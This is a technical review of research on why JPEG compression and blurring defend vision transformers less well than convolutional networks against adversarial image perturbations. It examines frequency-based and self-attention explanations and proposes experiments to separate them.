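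Most of the side-by-side evidence concerns JPEG. In the 2021 study, "blurring" means median smoothing, and the two studies by Räber and colleagues don't include blurring. The claim that blurring works less well for transformers therefore rests largely on a single experiment with one filter and one window size. That result may not hold for Gaussian blur, which weakens fine speckle that a median filter can leave at full strength.

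*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems (2026)* tests Gaussian blur only on convolutional networks (ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and MobileNetV2), so it can't show whether blur works less well for vision transformers. It covers blurs with σ = 0.5, 1 and 2 pixels, JPEG at three qualities, and median filtering, all against FGSM attacks on 500 small images.

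Another baseline in *DRIFT*, BaRT, comes closest to a Gaussian-blur comparison. It applies a random series of transformations to each image, including blurs, added noise and colour shifts. With five transformations, accuracy under PGD was 23 percent for ResNet-v2-50, 28 percent for Inception-v3, 29 percent for DeiT-S and 31 percent for ViT-B/16, so the convolutional networks had no advantage. Because BaRT mixes several kinds of transformation, the result does not isolate the effect of the blurs, but it does not support the idea that transformers respond poorly to every kind of preprocessing.

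These comparisons also never test JPEG or blurring as a defence for Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, or ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several design features from transformers. Testing either network would help separate the effect of attention from the effects of the other differences between a ResNet50 and a ViT-B/16.

Each network faced its own perturbations, so the tests also don't show whether those made for ViT-B/16 pass through the filter more easily or the network is more sensitive to what remains of them. Giving both networks the same attacked images would do little to settle this, because *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* reports that perturbations computed for a ViT rarely fool a ResNet, and the reverse. Separating the two explanations requires examining the perturbations themselves, beginning with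 the frequencies they occupy.

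## The explanation from frequency: the filters keep what fools a transformer

Blurring and JPEG weaken fine patterns and keep coarse ones. If attacks on convolutional networks work through fine patterns and attacks on plain transformers work through coarse ones, the same filter would remove most of what fools a ResNet but leave most of what fools a ViT. This would be true even if neither network were harder to fool in general.

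This view fits an odd result in the side-by-side tests. JPEG lowered the transformer's accuracy on clean images less than the ResNet's, yet it restored the correct classification for far fewer of the transformer's attacked images. Removing fine detail should have little effect on a network that recognises objects by their coarse patterns, or on an attack that works by altering those patterns.

Researchers can test this view's predictions without using any defence. The coarse (low-frequency) part of a perturbation should be enough to fool a ViT but not a ResNet. An attacker who can choose any frequencies should choose low ones against a ViT and high ones against a ResNet. Several teams tested such predictions between 2021 and 2025, and most of their results support them. However, maps of where the perturbations' energy lies seem to show the reverse.

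### Attacked images with the detail removed

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They took the Fourier transform of each image, which writes it as a sum of waves, kept only the waves inside a circle around the lowest frequency, and transformed back. The circle's diameter is a fraction s of the image's side. The filter keeps waves that repeat every 2/s pixels or more, so s = 0.25 keeps periods of 8 pixels and longer.

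Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and a PGD attack with ε = 8 grey levels. For four CNNs (ResNet-18, a Wide ResNet, VGG-16 and DenseNet), accuracy on attacked images rose as the circle grew, peaked at around 40 percent, and then fell to 0, while accuracy on clean images kept rising to its normal level. The gap between the two curves is the accuracy lost to the attack at each level of detail. With the smallest circles, this gap was near zero for the CNNs but already 10 to 20 points for ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. The transformers' accuracy on attacked images also started to fall at lower frequencies than the CNNs' did. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast on two other datasets, and with FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack in place of PGD.

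The result at the coarse end is weaker than it looks, because the gap can't be larger than the accuracy on clean images at the same level of blur. If a CNN recognises hardly any heavily blurred images, its gap will be close to zero whatever the perturbation does. Transformers may show a gap there partly because they still recognise some of those images. Dividing each gap by the clean accuracy at the same level of blur would remove this effect.

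Even with the best cut-off, the CNNs correctly classified only 40 percent of the attacked images, so low-pass filtering at this budget is a poor defence for them too.

The cut-offs don't carry over directly to JPEG on ImageNet either. A wave that repeats four times across a CIFAR-10 image has a period of 8 pixels, but one that repeats four times across a 224-pixel photograph has a period of 56. The effect of a median filter or a JPEG encoder depends on the period in pixels, so it is very different for these two waves.

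In a further test, on ResNet-18 only, Chen and colleagues kept the picture sharp by joining the low frequencies of the attacked image to the high frequencies of the clean one. Because the Fourier transform is linear, the result is the clean image plus the coarse part of the perturbation. The attack's middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage to a normally trained ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it to a ResNet-18 trained on attacked images. Training alone can therefore shift the harmful part of an attack towards coarser patterns.

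### The coarse part of the perturbation on its own

Shao and colleagues had already made the same separation on ImageNet, for both kinds of network. They computed an ordinary 40-step PGD attack x_pgd, filtered only the difference between it and the clean image x, and added the result back:

x_filtered = x + IDCT(M ⊙ DCT(x_pgd − x)).

Here M is a mask of ones and zeros, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and IDCT is the inverse DCT. The DCT is taken over the whole image, whereas JPEG applies it to 8×8 blocks.

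A blur defence gives the classifier Bx + Bδ, the blurred image plus the blurred perturbation. With this formula and a low-pass mask, the classifier instead receives x + Bδ, the sharp image plus the blurred perturbation, so any accuracy lost comes from the part of the perturbation that the mask lets through.

The low-pass mask keeps the 32×32 coarsest of the 224×224 coefficients, or 2 percent, which represent patterns with periods of about 14 pixels or more. The high-pass mask keeps 192×192 coefficients, or 73 percent. If the masks are squares in opposite corners of the grid, as their sizes suggest, both exclude the remaining quarter, which represents patterns that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other, such as narrow vertical stripes.

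The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent, with the budgets converted to grey levels. At ε = 2.6, the complete perturbation left all these networks with accuracies below 2 percent.

| Network | Clean | Coarse part, ε = 2.6 | Fine part, ε = 2.6 | Coarse part, ε = 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 59.8 | 40.4 | 56.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 49.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 42.0 |
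| ViT-B/16-Res (hybrid) | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 75.1 |
| T2T-ViT-14 (hybrid) | 80.1 | 75.8 | 3.1 | 74.3 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 59.8 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 74.3 |
| ResNet50-swsl | 81.2 | 71.6 | 2.2 | 72.5 |
| ResNeXt50 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 61.5 |

MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, as a ViT does, but mixes them without attention. ResNet50-swsl is a ResNet50 with extra pretraining on 940 million hashtagged images.

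The "fine part" column strongly supports one half of the view. Fine patterns alone reduce ResNeXt50's accuracy to 3 percent, almost as low as the complete attack, while ViT-B/16 keeps 33 percent and ViT-L/16 keeps 48. An attack on a plain transformer therefore needs something besides the fine patterns that work against a convolutional network.

The "coarse part" column gives less support to the other half of the explanation. At ε = 2.6, ViT-B/16 lost 20 points to the coarse part and ResNeXt50 lost 19. Each figure comes from 1,000 attacked images, which gives a margin of error of about ±3 points, so these losses are indistinguishable. The plain transformers did lose more at the largest budget, where the coarse part lowered ViT-B/16 by 26 points, ViT-L/16 by 37 and ResNeXt50 by 16. Even there, the 10-point difference between ViT-B/16 and ResNeXt50 is small compared with the 68-point gap between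 them after JPEG in the 2021 filter tests.

The column doesn't separate transformers from convolutional networks either. ConvNeXt-S and the hybrids lost only 4 to 6 points at the smaller budget. ResNeXt50 is similar to the plain ViTs on this measure, although JPEG helps it about as much as it helps T2T-ViT-14.

The two experiments may not conflict, because the mask removes much more than the defences do. The mask deletes everything with a period shorter than about 14 pixels, while JPEG at Q = 65 can keep some of these patterns. For brightness stripes with a period of 8 pixels, the quantisation step is 7, and an attacker with ε = 4 can change the coefficient by about 30. On a flat block, JPEG would round this change to four steps and decode it as 28. Stripes with a period of 4 pixels can also survive, since their step is 17 and the attacker can change their coefficient by up to 32.

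That leaves a middle band, with periods from about 4 to 14 pixels, that JPEG can pass but the low-pass mask can't. Both sets of results make sense if attacks on ViT-B/16 do much of their damage in this band and attacks on ResNeXt50 do theirs at still finer scales. The "fine part" column can't confirm this because its mask lumps the middle band together with the finest patterns. If it were true, the frequency explanation would only require what fools a transformer to be coarse enough to pass through the filter, which is a much weaker condition than being coarse compared with the object in the image.

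### Attackers who can choose their frequencies

PGD changes pixels, and its gradient steps may favour some frequencies over others. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) suspected, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, that the usual attacks mostly disturb high frequencies and so make CNNs look less robust than they are. They built an attack that can also change an image's Fourier transform directly.

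Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which is its position. The attacked image is

X′ = F⁻¹{ M · δ_mag · exp(i(φ + δ_phase)) } + δ_pixel,

where M and φ are the magnitudes and phases of the clean image and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. In the main experiments only one of the three perturbations is active at a time. The attack minimises λ times the L2 distance between X′ and X, minus the classification loss, so a smaller λ gives a stronger attack and a more distorted image. Kim and colleagues then compared success rates at equal distortion.

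The pixel attack worked best against ResNet50 and ResNet152, and the phase attack worked best against ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and Swin-B. When attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in phase or magnitude. These trends disappeared above 45 to 50 decibels, where the typical change is about one grey level and fewer attacks succeed. Models pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k gave similar results, so extra training data doesn't seem to explain the difference.

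The distortions were also consistent with the frequency explanation. The phase attack changed mainly high frequencies on ResNet50 and mainly low frequencies on the other networks. When Kim and colleagues restricted the attack to the highest frequencies, it became more effective against ResNet50 but less effective against ViT-B/16 than any other version they tried.

Shifting a wave of magnitude M by an angle θ changes the image by 2M · sin(θ/2) at that frequency, so the same shift has a larger effect at frequencies where M is larger. In photographs, these are the low frequencies. The phase attack is therefore biased towards coarse patterns, whatever the network. This bias can't explain why the distortion moved to high frequencies for ResNet50, which makes the difference between the networks more convincing.

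These results may not explain the filter tests, though. The pixel attack can change every pixel freely, so it could produce any image that the phase attack produces. If the phase attack fools ViT-B/16 with less distortion, the pixel attack must have missed a perturbation within its reach. The restricted attack on ResNet50 shows the same thing, since an attack on all frequencies could have changed only the highest ones. Kim and colleagues demonstrate that transformers have weaknesses at low frequencies, but also that optimisation over pixels often fails to find them, and the filter tests used PGD, which optimises over pixels.

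Kim and colleagues offer another reason for the strength of the phase attack, largely unrelated to frequency. They moved images step by step from clean to attacked and tracked the features in the last layer before classification. In ViT-B and Swin-B, these features moved in a nearly straight line under the phase attack but turned sharply under the pixel attack. Sharp turns would make it harder for a gradient method to keep going in a useful direction.

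DeiT-S was an exception and behaved more like a ResNet. Kim and colleagues think this is because it was trained to imitate a CNN. A version trained without the CNN was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers.

### What the networks use in clean images

The frequency view assumes that transformers rely more on coarse patterns in the first place. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, tested this by filtering clean images and measuring accuracy at each bandwidth. As a low-pass filter removed more detail, the CNNs' accuracy fell faster than the transformers'. Without a filter, the ResNet50 with extra pretraining classified 96 percent of the test images correctly and ViT-L/16 classified 89 percent. With a narrow enough low-pass filter, ViT-L/16 was ahead. A high-pass filter, which removes coarse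 patterns, hurt the ViTs most. (One sentence in the paper has CNNs relying on low frequencies, but it is clearly a slip, since the curves and the conclusion have it the other way round.)

These curves explain well why JPEG lowers a transformer's accuracy on clean images less than a convolutional network's, but they are only indirect evidence about attacks. A network can recognise objects by coarse patterns and still misclassify them when fine noise is added. This happened to ViT-B/16 in the filtered PGD results, where fine patterns alone lowered its accuracy by 42 points, twice as much as coarse ones did.

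Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, measured more directly how noise affects each model. They added a wave of a single frequency to each of 1,000 ImageNet images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for frequencies across the whole spectrum. The median error rate over all frequencies was 40 percent for ResNet-50 and 8 percent for ViT-L/16. The ResNet's error rate was highest for high-frequency waves, as the frequency explanation predicts.

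In the same test, BiT, a much larger ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21k, had a median error rate of 16 percent and was insensitive to most frequencies, much like the ViT. Size and training data therefore account for a large part of the difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 in this test. They may also affect every other comparison between an ordinary ResNet and a ViT pretrained on more data, including the 2021 filter tests.

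### Maps that seem to show the reverse

Paul and Chen also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with DeepFool, took the DCT of each perturbation and mapped its energy (the square of each coefficient). The energy spread over almost the whole spectrum for ViT-B/16 but was concentrated at low frequencies for ResNet-50 and BiT.

Aldahdooh and colleagues drew similar maps for several attacks and described the same contrast. They interpreted a wide spread as a sign of robustness, since the attacker has to disturb more of the spectrum to succeed.

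Taken at face value, these maps suggest that the filters will fail on ResNets, because a low-pass filter would leave a ResNet's low-frequency perturbation almost intact and remove much of the ViT's. But Aldahdooh and colleagues found in their own tests that the filters worked better on ResNets than on ViTs. They explain this result by noting that median smoothing and JPEG mainly affect high frequencies, but they don't say why that should help the ResNets, whose perturbations, by their own account, lie mostly at low frequencies.

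Part of the trouble is how people read such maps. A map shows energy per coefficient, and most coefficients represent fine detail. The coarsest 32×32 block of a 224×224 map takes up only 2 percent of its area. If each coefficient in this block had ten times the energy of a coefficient elsewhere, the map would have a bright corner, and people would describe the energy as concentrated there. Yet the block would hold 10,240 units of energy and the rest of the map 49,152. A filter that kept only the bright corner would therefore keep 17 percent of the energy and remove 83 percent.

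Chen and colleagues plotted a different quantity, the ratio of the attacked image's spectrum to the clean image's. For ResNet-18, this ratio was highest at high frequencies. Clean photographs have little energy there, so even a perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would look strongly high-frequency in this plot. Similar perturbations can therefore appear low-frequency in one study and high-frequency in another.

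### Energy is not effect

A filter restores the correct prediction if it removes the part of the perturbation that caused the error, which may not be the part with the most energy. A toy example with two frequency bands shows how much these parts can differ.

A classifier's margin is its score for the correct class minus its score for the best wrong class. In this example, the margin is 12 on the clean image, so an attack succeeds if it lowers the margin by more than 12. Network C is more sensitive to fine patterns, so each unit of fine perturbation lowers its margin by 5 and each unit of coarse perturbation lowers it by 1. For network T, these numbers are reversed.

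| | Network C | Network T |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse amplitude of the perturbation | 4 | 3 |
| Fine amplitude of the perturbation | 2 | 3 |
| Share of energy in the coarse band | 80% | 50% |
| Margin lost to the coarse part | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Margin lost to the fine part | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Total loss | 14 (fooled) | 18 (fooled) |
| Loss after a filter removes the fine part | 4 (correct again) | 15 (still fooled) |

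An energy map would show a low-frequency perturbation for network C and one spread evenly across frequencies for network T, as the published maps do for ResNets and ViTs. The filter still protects C but not T.

The example proves that energy and effect can differ, but not that a real attack would produce these perturbations. An attack that finds the shortest perturbation that fools the network wouldn't. When the margin falls linearly, as it does here, that perturbation's amplitude in each band is proportional to the network's sensitivity there. For network C, the fine amplitude is five times the coarse amplitude, which puts 96 percent of the energy in the fine band. Each band's share of the energy then equals its share of the effect.

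DeepFool searches for this kind of perturbation by treating the decision boundary as flat. Paul and Chen's DeepFool map should therefore be a fairly good guide to effect, at least for small perturbations, and the distinction between energy and effect is not a reason to dismiss it.

### Minimal attacks and attacks with a fixed budget

A simpler answer is that filters do stop DeepFool. In the Imagenette tests, JPEG undid nearly all the damage from DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on both networks, which is consistent with a map of DeepFool perturbations that predicts no disadvantage for the transformer. The relevant maps are those for PGD and other fixed-budget attacks, which the filters fail to stop.

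The perturbations differ greatly in size. On 0-to-1 pixel values, Benz and colleagues report an L2 norm of 0.43 for DeepFool perturbations against ViT-B/16 and 0.29 against ResNet-50. A perturbation that moves every value by 4 grey levels has a norm of 6.1, at least 14 times either figure. Gradients as close to the clean image as DeepFool's may not resemble those further out, where PGD takes most of its steps.

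The maps do change with the attack. This table gives the verbal descriptions in the two 2021 papers.

| Attack | Kind | Spread of the perturbation's energy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Minimal | ViT-B/16 over almost the whole spectrum, ResNet-50 and BiT at low frequencies |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | Minimal | Plain ViTs much wider than ResNet |
| PGD, L1 budget | Fixed budget | ResNets wider than ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 |
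| PGD, L2 budget | Fixed budget | Hybrids wider than all the others |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 1 grey level | Fixed budget | ViT-S/16 wider than the others |
| FGSM, L∞ budget of 1 grey level | Fixed budget | Hybrids wider than the others |

Perturbations against plain ViTs have the widest spectra under both minimal attacks. The order varies under fixed budgets, and it reverses for two of the three plain ViTs under PGD with an L1 budget. Paul and Chen also plotted PGD perturbations for ViT-L/16 and a BiT of comparable size, and found them "smoother in case of ViT". A smoother perturbation has more of its energy at low frequencies, so the same paper contains evidence for both accounts, from two different attacks.

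The frequency view still does not easily explain the L∞ result for ViT-S/16. JPEG recovered only 8 percent of this network's attacked images, although that was at a budget four times as large. The evidence is also thin, since Aldahdooh and colleagues print maps for sample images and give no averages over their 1,000 attacked images. Their figure for PGD at ε = 4, the budget of the filter tests, compares ResNet50 with T2T-ViT-14. T2T-ViT-14 is a hybrid for which JPEG works well, so the figure is of little use for judging plain transformers.

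PGD may also differ from minimal attacks because, with an L∞ budget, each step uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the gradient is the sum of a coarse pattern of height 1 and a fine pattern that alternates between +0.8 and −0.8 from pixel to pixel. Neighbouring pixels then have gradients of 1.8 and 0.2. Both are positive, so the step raises both pixels by the same amount and the fine pattern disappears, although it held 39 percent of the gradient's energy. If the fine pattern alternated between +1.2 and −1.2 instead, neighbouring gradients would have opposite signs and the step would contain only the fine pattern. A small difference between two networks' gradients could therefore become a large difference between their PGD perturbations, though the effect would be weaker with real gradients because they mix many patterns.

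Some evidence counts against this mechanism, at least for CNNs. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the spectra of nearly 2,000 successful perturbations for each of its ResNet-18 variants. PGD with an L2 budget, PGD with an L∞ budget and FGSM all gave much the same spectrum.

The spectra had little energy at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high end. The frequency explanation requires this pattern for a CNN, but it is the opposite of how the DCT maps have been described. The paper describes each point of the spectrum as a sum over all waves of one frequency in one passage and as an average in another. Because there are more waves at high frequencies, a sum would rise even for random noise, whereas a rising average would be evidence that fixed-budget attacks on a ResNet favour fine patterns.

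### Changing what a network relies on

That study is also relevant to a stronger claim often made alongside the frequency view. Shao and colleagues argued in 2021 that ViTs resist attacks better than CNNs because they learn fewer high-frequency features. If so, making a CNN rely more on lower frequencies should make it more robust too.

Shao, Ren and colleagues began with networks trained to match recordings from the human visual cortex. These networks were more robust than ordinary ones and relied somewhat more on low frequencies. They then tried to produce the same robustness by manipulating frequencies alone. In 30 or 50 percent of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside a chosen frequency band. This destroys the shapes at those frequencies but keeps the contrast, so the network could learn useful shapes from those images only inside the band.

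The training moved attacks on the new networks towards the chosen bands. A bias towards low frequencies changed the spectra far more than matching the brain recordings had, but it improved robustness only modestly. A bias towards periods of 4 to 8 pixels made the networks less robust. So a CNN's frequency bias doesn't determine its robustness.

This is evidence against frequency as a general explanation of robustness, but not as an explanation of the filter tests, because these networks were tested without a filter. The frequency explanation concerns whether a successful perturbation survives JPEG compression, and a network could be easy to fool with either low- or high-frequency perturbations.

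The biased networks would make a good test of the frequency explanation because they are all ResNet-18s, without patches or attention, and differ only in their training images. If frequency explains the gap, JPEG should recover fewer attacked images for the networks with a low-frequency bias than for an ordinary ResNet-18, and the recovery rate should fall as more of the attack's effect moves into the frequencies that JPEG keeps.

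### The experiment that would decide it

Settling the matter for the networks in the filter tests would require attacking ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 in the same frequency band. The attacker would run PGD on each network but project the perturbation onto one band after every step: periods above 14 pixels, between 4 and 14, or below 4. Filtering a finished attack, as in the 2021 experiment, isn't enough, because what remains was never optimised to work alone. The researchers would keep only the images on which each attack fools its network without a defence, then apply the same JPEG setting and median filter to both sets.

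If frequency explains the gap, the two networks should recover at similar rates when the attacks on them use the same frequency band. Both should recover few images from coarse attacks and many from the finest ones, and the gap under ordinary PGD should arise because the attacks on the two networks use different bands. If ViT-B/16 still recovers far fewer images when both attacks use the finest band, something other than frequency must be responsible.

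A further test would show whether the part of the attack that survives compression is enough to fool the model by itself. For a JPEG encoder J, this surviving perturbation is J(x + δ) − J(x). Adding it to the original clean image x separates its effect from the damage that compression does to the picture, as the filtered PGD test did for a simple mask. If ViT-B/16 misclassifies the resulting images about as often as it misclassifies the compressed attacked images, the surviving perturbation accounts for the failure. If it classifies most of them correctly, the surviving perturbation fools it only in combination with the compression damage, which a map of the perturbation's frequencies could not show.

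## The explanation from patches and self-attention

Attacks on plain transformers may rely on patterns too coarse for JPEG to remove, but the frequency explanation gives no reason for this. The patch projection and self-attention are two parts of a ViT that have no counterpart in a ResNet. Several papers describe self-attention as a low-pass filter. If it removes fine patterns inside the network, an attacker would have to use coarse ones, which survive JPEG. Hybrid transformers offer a test of this idea because they keep self-attention but make their tokens in other ways.

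### How each network takes in fine detail

The patch projection in ViT-B/16 can preserve all the detail in a patch because it has as many outputs as inputs. For example, its weights could compute the DCT of each colour channel, which keeps every frequency and can be inverted exactly.

A ViT's patches do not overlap, so no token initially contains both sides of a patch border. ResNet50's first layer places a 7×7 window at every second pixel in each direction, so a typical pixel belongs to about 12 windows. If a thin line moves two pixels to the right, this layer's responses move by one position but otherwise stay the same. In a ViT, the same shift changes the content of the patch and can produce a very different token. The ViT has to learn separately what the line looks like at each position in a patch.

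Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, suggest that this makes it harder for a ViT to use edges and lines. They compared ViT-B with two ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. ViT-B was the most accurate on complete images, with 82.0 percent against 81.6 for ResNet-101 and 79.8 for ResNet-50. It also did better on images with only their low frequencies, but both ResNets did better on those with only their high frequencies.

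Shao and colleagues looked for the same difference in the features from each network's first block. Edges and lines were obvious in the ResNets' feature maps and hard to find in those of ViT-B/16. However, to get maps of equal size, they gave the CNNs images 224 pixels wide and the transformers images 1,792 pixels wide. At eight times the width, a 16×16 patch covers only 2×2 pixels of the smaller image, so a ViT's map would look smoother whatever the network had learned. Their comparison between transformers is fairer because the T2T-ViT and the plain ViT received the same enlarged images. The T2T-ViT's maps contained more fine structure.

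### Why self-attention averages

A self-attention layer averages the tokens using a matrix of weights with one row per token. Softmax makes all the weights positive and each row sum to one, so repeated averaging pulls the tokens towards each other.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved a formal version of this observation in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*. They split the tokens into their mean and the deviations from it, and called the deviations the high-frequency component. Applying the same attention matrix repeatedly drives the ratio of the deviations to the mean to zero, whatever the attention scores are. They also extended the result to layers with different attention matrices.

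Take two tokens with the values 10 and 2, and let each give itself a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25. After one layer the values are

0.75 · 10 + 0.25 · 2 = 8 and 0.25 · 10 + 0.75 · 2 = 4.

The mean is still 6, but the gap has fallen from 8 to 4. It halves in each further layer and is about 0.002 after twelve layers.

A real transformer layer also multiplies the averaged values by learned value and projection weights, then adds the result to the old tokens through a residual connection. This table shows the effect on the example, with a single number in place of the learned weights.

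| | Tokens | Mean | Gap | Gap ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 and 2 | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| Attention alone | 8 and 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| With residual connection, weight 1 | 18 and 6 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| With residual connection, weight −0.5 | 6 and 0 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |

With a weight of 1, the residual connection slows the smoothing but doesn't stop it, because the mean grows faster than the gap. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens in general and that the dilution of high frequencies is "inevitable" as a ViT gets deeper. The last row is a counterexample, because a negative weight subtracts more from the mean than from the gap. In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) study a simplified transformer that repeats one layer with fixed attention and weights. They prove more generally that whether its tokens converge depends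 on the eigenvalues of the value and projection weights.

Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, can also undo the averaging. For example, a layer that subtracts 5 and replaces negative results with zero turns 8 and 4 into 3 and 0, which raises the ratio of their difference to their mean from 0.67 to 2. Wang and colleagues calculate only an upper limit on the deviations from the mean, so their statement that such layers amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor may not hold, and it doesn't in this example.

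How much smoothing takes place therefore has to be measured in trained networks. Dovonon and colleagues found that tokens became more alike with depth in four ImageNet models, including ViT-B and ViT-L, but less alike in a small ViT trained on CIFAR. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022), Park and Kim took the Fourier transform of a ViT's feature maps after each layer. Feed-forward layers raised the high frequencies, and attention layers mostly reduced them, except early in the network, where attention raised them too. Over the whole network, the ViT tended to reduce high frequencies, while a ResNet amplified them.

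The low-pass description is thus reasonable for the later attention layers of an ImageNet ViT, although low-pass behaviour is a tendency of trained networks and not a mathematical necessity. The description is still common. For example, *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) derives an exponential loss of high frequencies for a stack of pure attention layers, and pairs each attention matrix with a complementary high-pass filter to compensate for this loss.

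### Averaging tokens is different from blurring pixels

These papers measure frequency across the grid of tokens, whereas JPEG and blurring act on frequencies in the image. In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, the highest frequency the token grid can represent alternates from one patch to the next, so its period is 32 pixels. Detail finer than a patch is stored in the 768 numbers of each token.

If an attack adds the same one-pixel checkerboard to the whole image, every patch contains the same pattern, so the projection adds the same vector to every token. Averaging identical vectors leaves them unchanged, so this pattern, the finest possible, passes through a low-pass attention layer intact. If the attack instead brightens one patch by 4 grey levels and darkens the next by 4, averaging the two tokens with equal weights cancels the change, while JPEG at Q = 65 keeps it almost unchanged. Attention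 and JPEG therefore have roughly opposite effects on these two patterns.

Random speckle, by contrast, changes each token differently, so averaging weakens it. This may help explain another of Park and Kim's results. When they added random noise from one band of image frequencies at a time, high-frequency noise lowered a ResNet's accuracy most, while low-frequency noise lowered a ViT's most. But an attacker with access to the gradients can use PGD to choose a fine pattern for each patch so that the effects on the tokens add up.

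The attacker can also change the averaging itself, because the network computes the attention weights from the image. If the attack in the two-token example changed both rows of weights to 0.1 and 0.9, both tokens would become 2.8. The gap between them would disappear, as the theorem predicts, but the mean would fall from 6 to 2.8 because the second token would have most of the weight.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained DeiT-small and ResNet50 with exactly the same settings and let an attacker replace all the pixels in one 16×16 square. This fooled DeiT-small on 61.5 percent of images and ResNet50 on 30.6 percent. Ordinary corruption, such as noise or blur, in 96 of the 196 patches fooled DeiT-small on only 7.4 percent of images, compared with 18.2 percent for ResNet50. The transformer's attention moved away from corrupted patches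 but towards adversarial ones. The one-square attack is very different from the faint, image-wide perturbations in the filter tests, but it shows that attention does not always dilute what an attacker adds.

### Frequency information at different depths

If the layers steadily filtered out high frequencies, fine detail would become harder to recover from one layer to the next. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested this on three pretrained vision transformers: two versions of CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. They divided each image's spectrum into 12 frequency bands and calculated each band's share of the energy. They then fitted a linear formula to predict each share from the network's internal features, and measured the correlation between predicted and true shares on 2,000 images not used to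 fit it.

On ImageNet, the average correlation was between 0.26 and 0.38 just after the patch projection, between 0.71 and 0.76 at middle depth, and between 0.52 and 0.60 at the end of the last layer. It rose in all frequency bands up to middle depth, then fell by 17 to 27 percent across the models and two image collections. The fall was about the same for fine and coarse patterns, whereas a low-pass filter should have removed the fine ones faster.

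This is consistent with the finding that tokens grow more alike, because similar tokens can all carry information about the fine texture of the whole image. But it counts against the inference that the network loses access to fine detail because attention smooths tokens. The evidence is indirect because Kitessa and Zhao used only linear formulas, did not study networks trained as ordinary classifiers, and did not attack any networks.

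They interpret the low values after the patch projection as a sign that the projection is itself a low-pass filter, but the measurement can't establish that, because the correlation would be poor even if the projection kept every detail. For this stage they averaged the tokens over the whole image, and every operation up to that point is linear. A stripe pattern and its negative have the same energy but push the averaged features in opposite directions, so no linear formula can assign a high energy to both.

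### Hybrid transformers behind the filters

Aldahdooh and colleagues included four hybrids in their tests of median smoothing and JPEG. T2T-ViT repeatedly merges tokens from overlapping windows, with attention layers between the merges. TNT keeps 16×16 patches but runs a second, smaller transformer inside each one and adds its output to the patch's token. ViT-Res-16 passes the image through a ResNet first. The table gives the results in percent for PGD at ε = 4, with three of the other networks for comparison.

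| Network | Error after median | Error after JPEG | Recovery, median | Recovery, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T-ViT-14 | 58.1 | 25.0 | 41.9 | 75.0 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 52.3 | 23.9 | 47.7 | 76.1 |
| TNT-S | 80.7 | 38.4 | 19.3 | 61.6 |
| ViT-Res-16 | 96.7 | 57.5 | 3.3 | 42.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.2 | 90.2 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| ResNet50 | 61.4 | 27.9 | 38.6 | 72.1 |
| VGG16 | 94.1 | 73.8 | 5.9 | 26.2 |

Both T2T-ViTs recovered at least as well as ResNet50, and TNT-S came fairly close with JPEG. All three have self-attention in every layer, so self-attention alone can't be what makes the filters fail. The number of attention layers doesn't seem to matter. T2T-ViT-24 has ten more than T2T-ViT-14 but recovered as many images after JPEG. Among the plain transformers, ViT-L/16 has three times as many layers as ViT-S/16 and did slightly better. If repeated averaging caused the failure, the deeper networks should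 have done worse.

Aldahdooh and colleagues credit the hybrids' better tokenization, which lets them use both local and global features. Shao and colleagues found that putting ResNet or T2T modules in front of a transformer brings back high-frequency features, along with the sensitivity to fine perturbations that the filtered PGD attacks had revealed in CNNs. With the smallest of their PGD budgets, about a quarter of a grey level, T2T-ViT-14 kept 37 percent accuracy without a filter and ViT-S/16 kept 55 percent. An attack on a T2T-ViT can use fine patterns, which JPEG removes. This would explain why the same modules make a transformer both easier to attack and easier to defend with JPEG.

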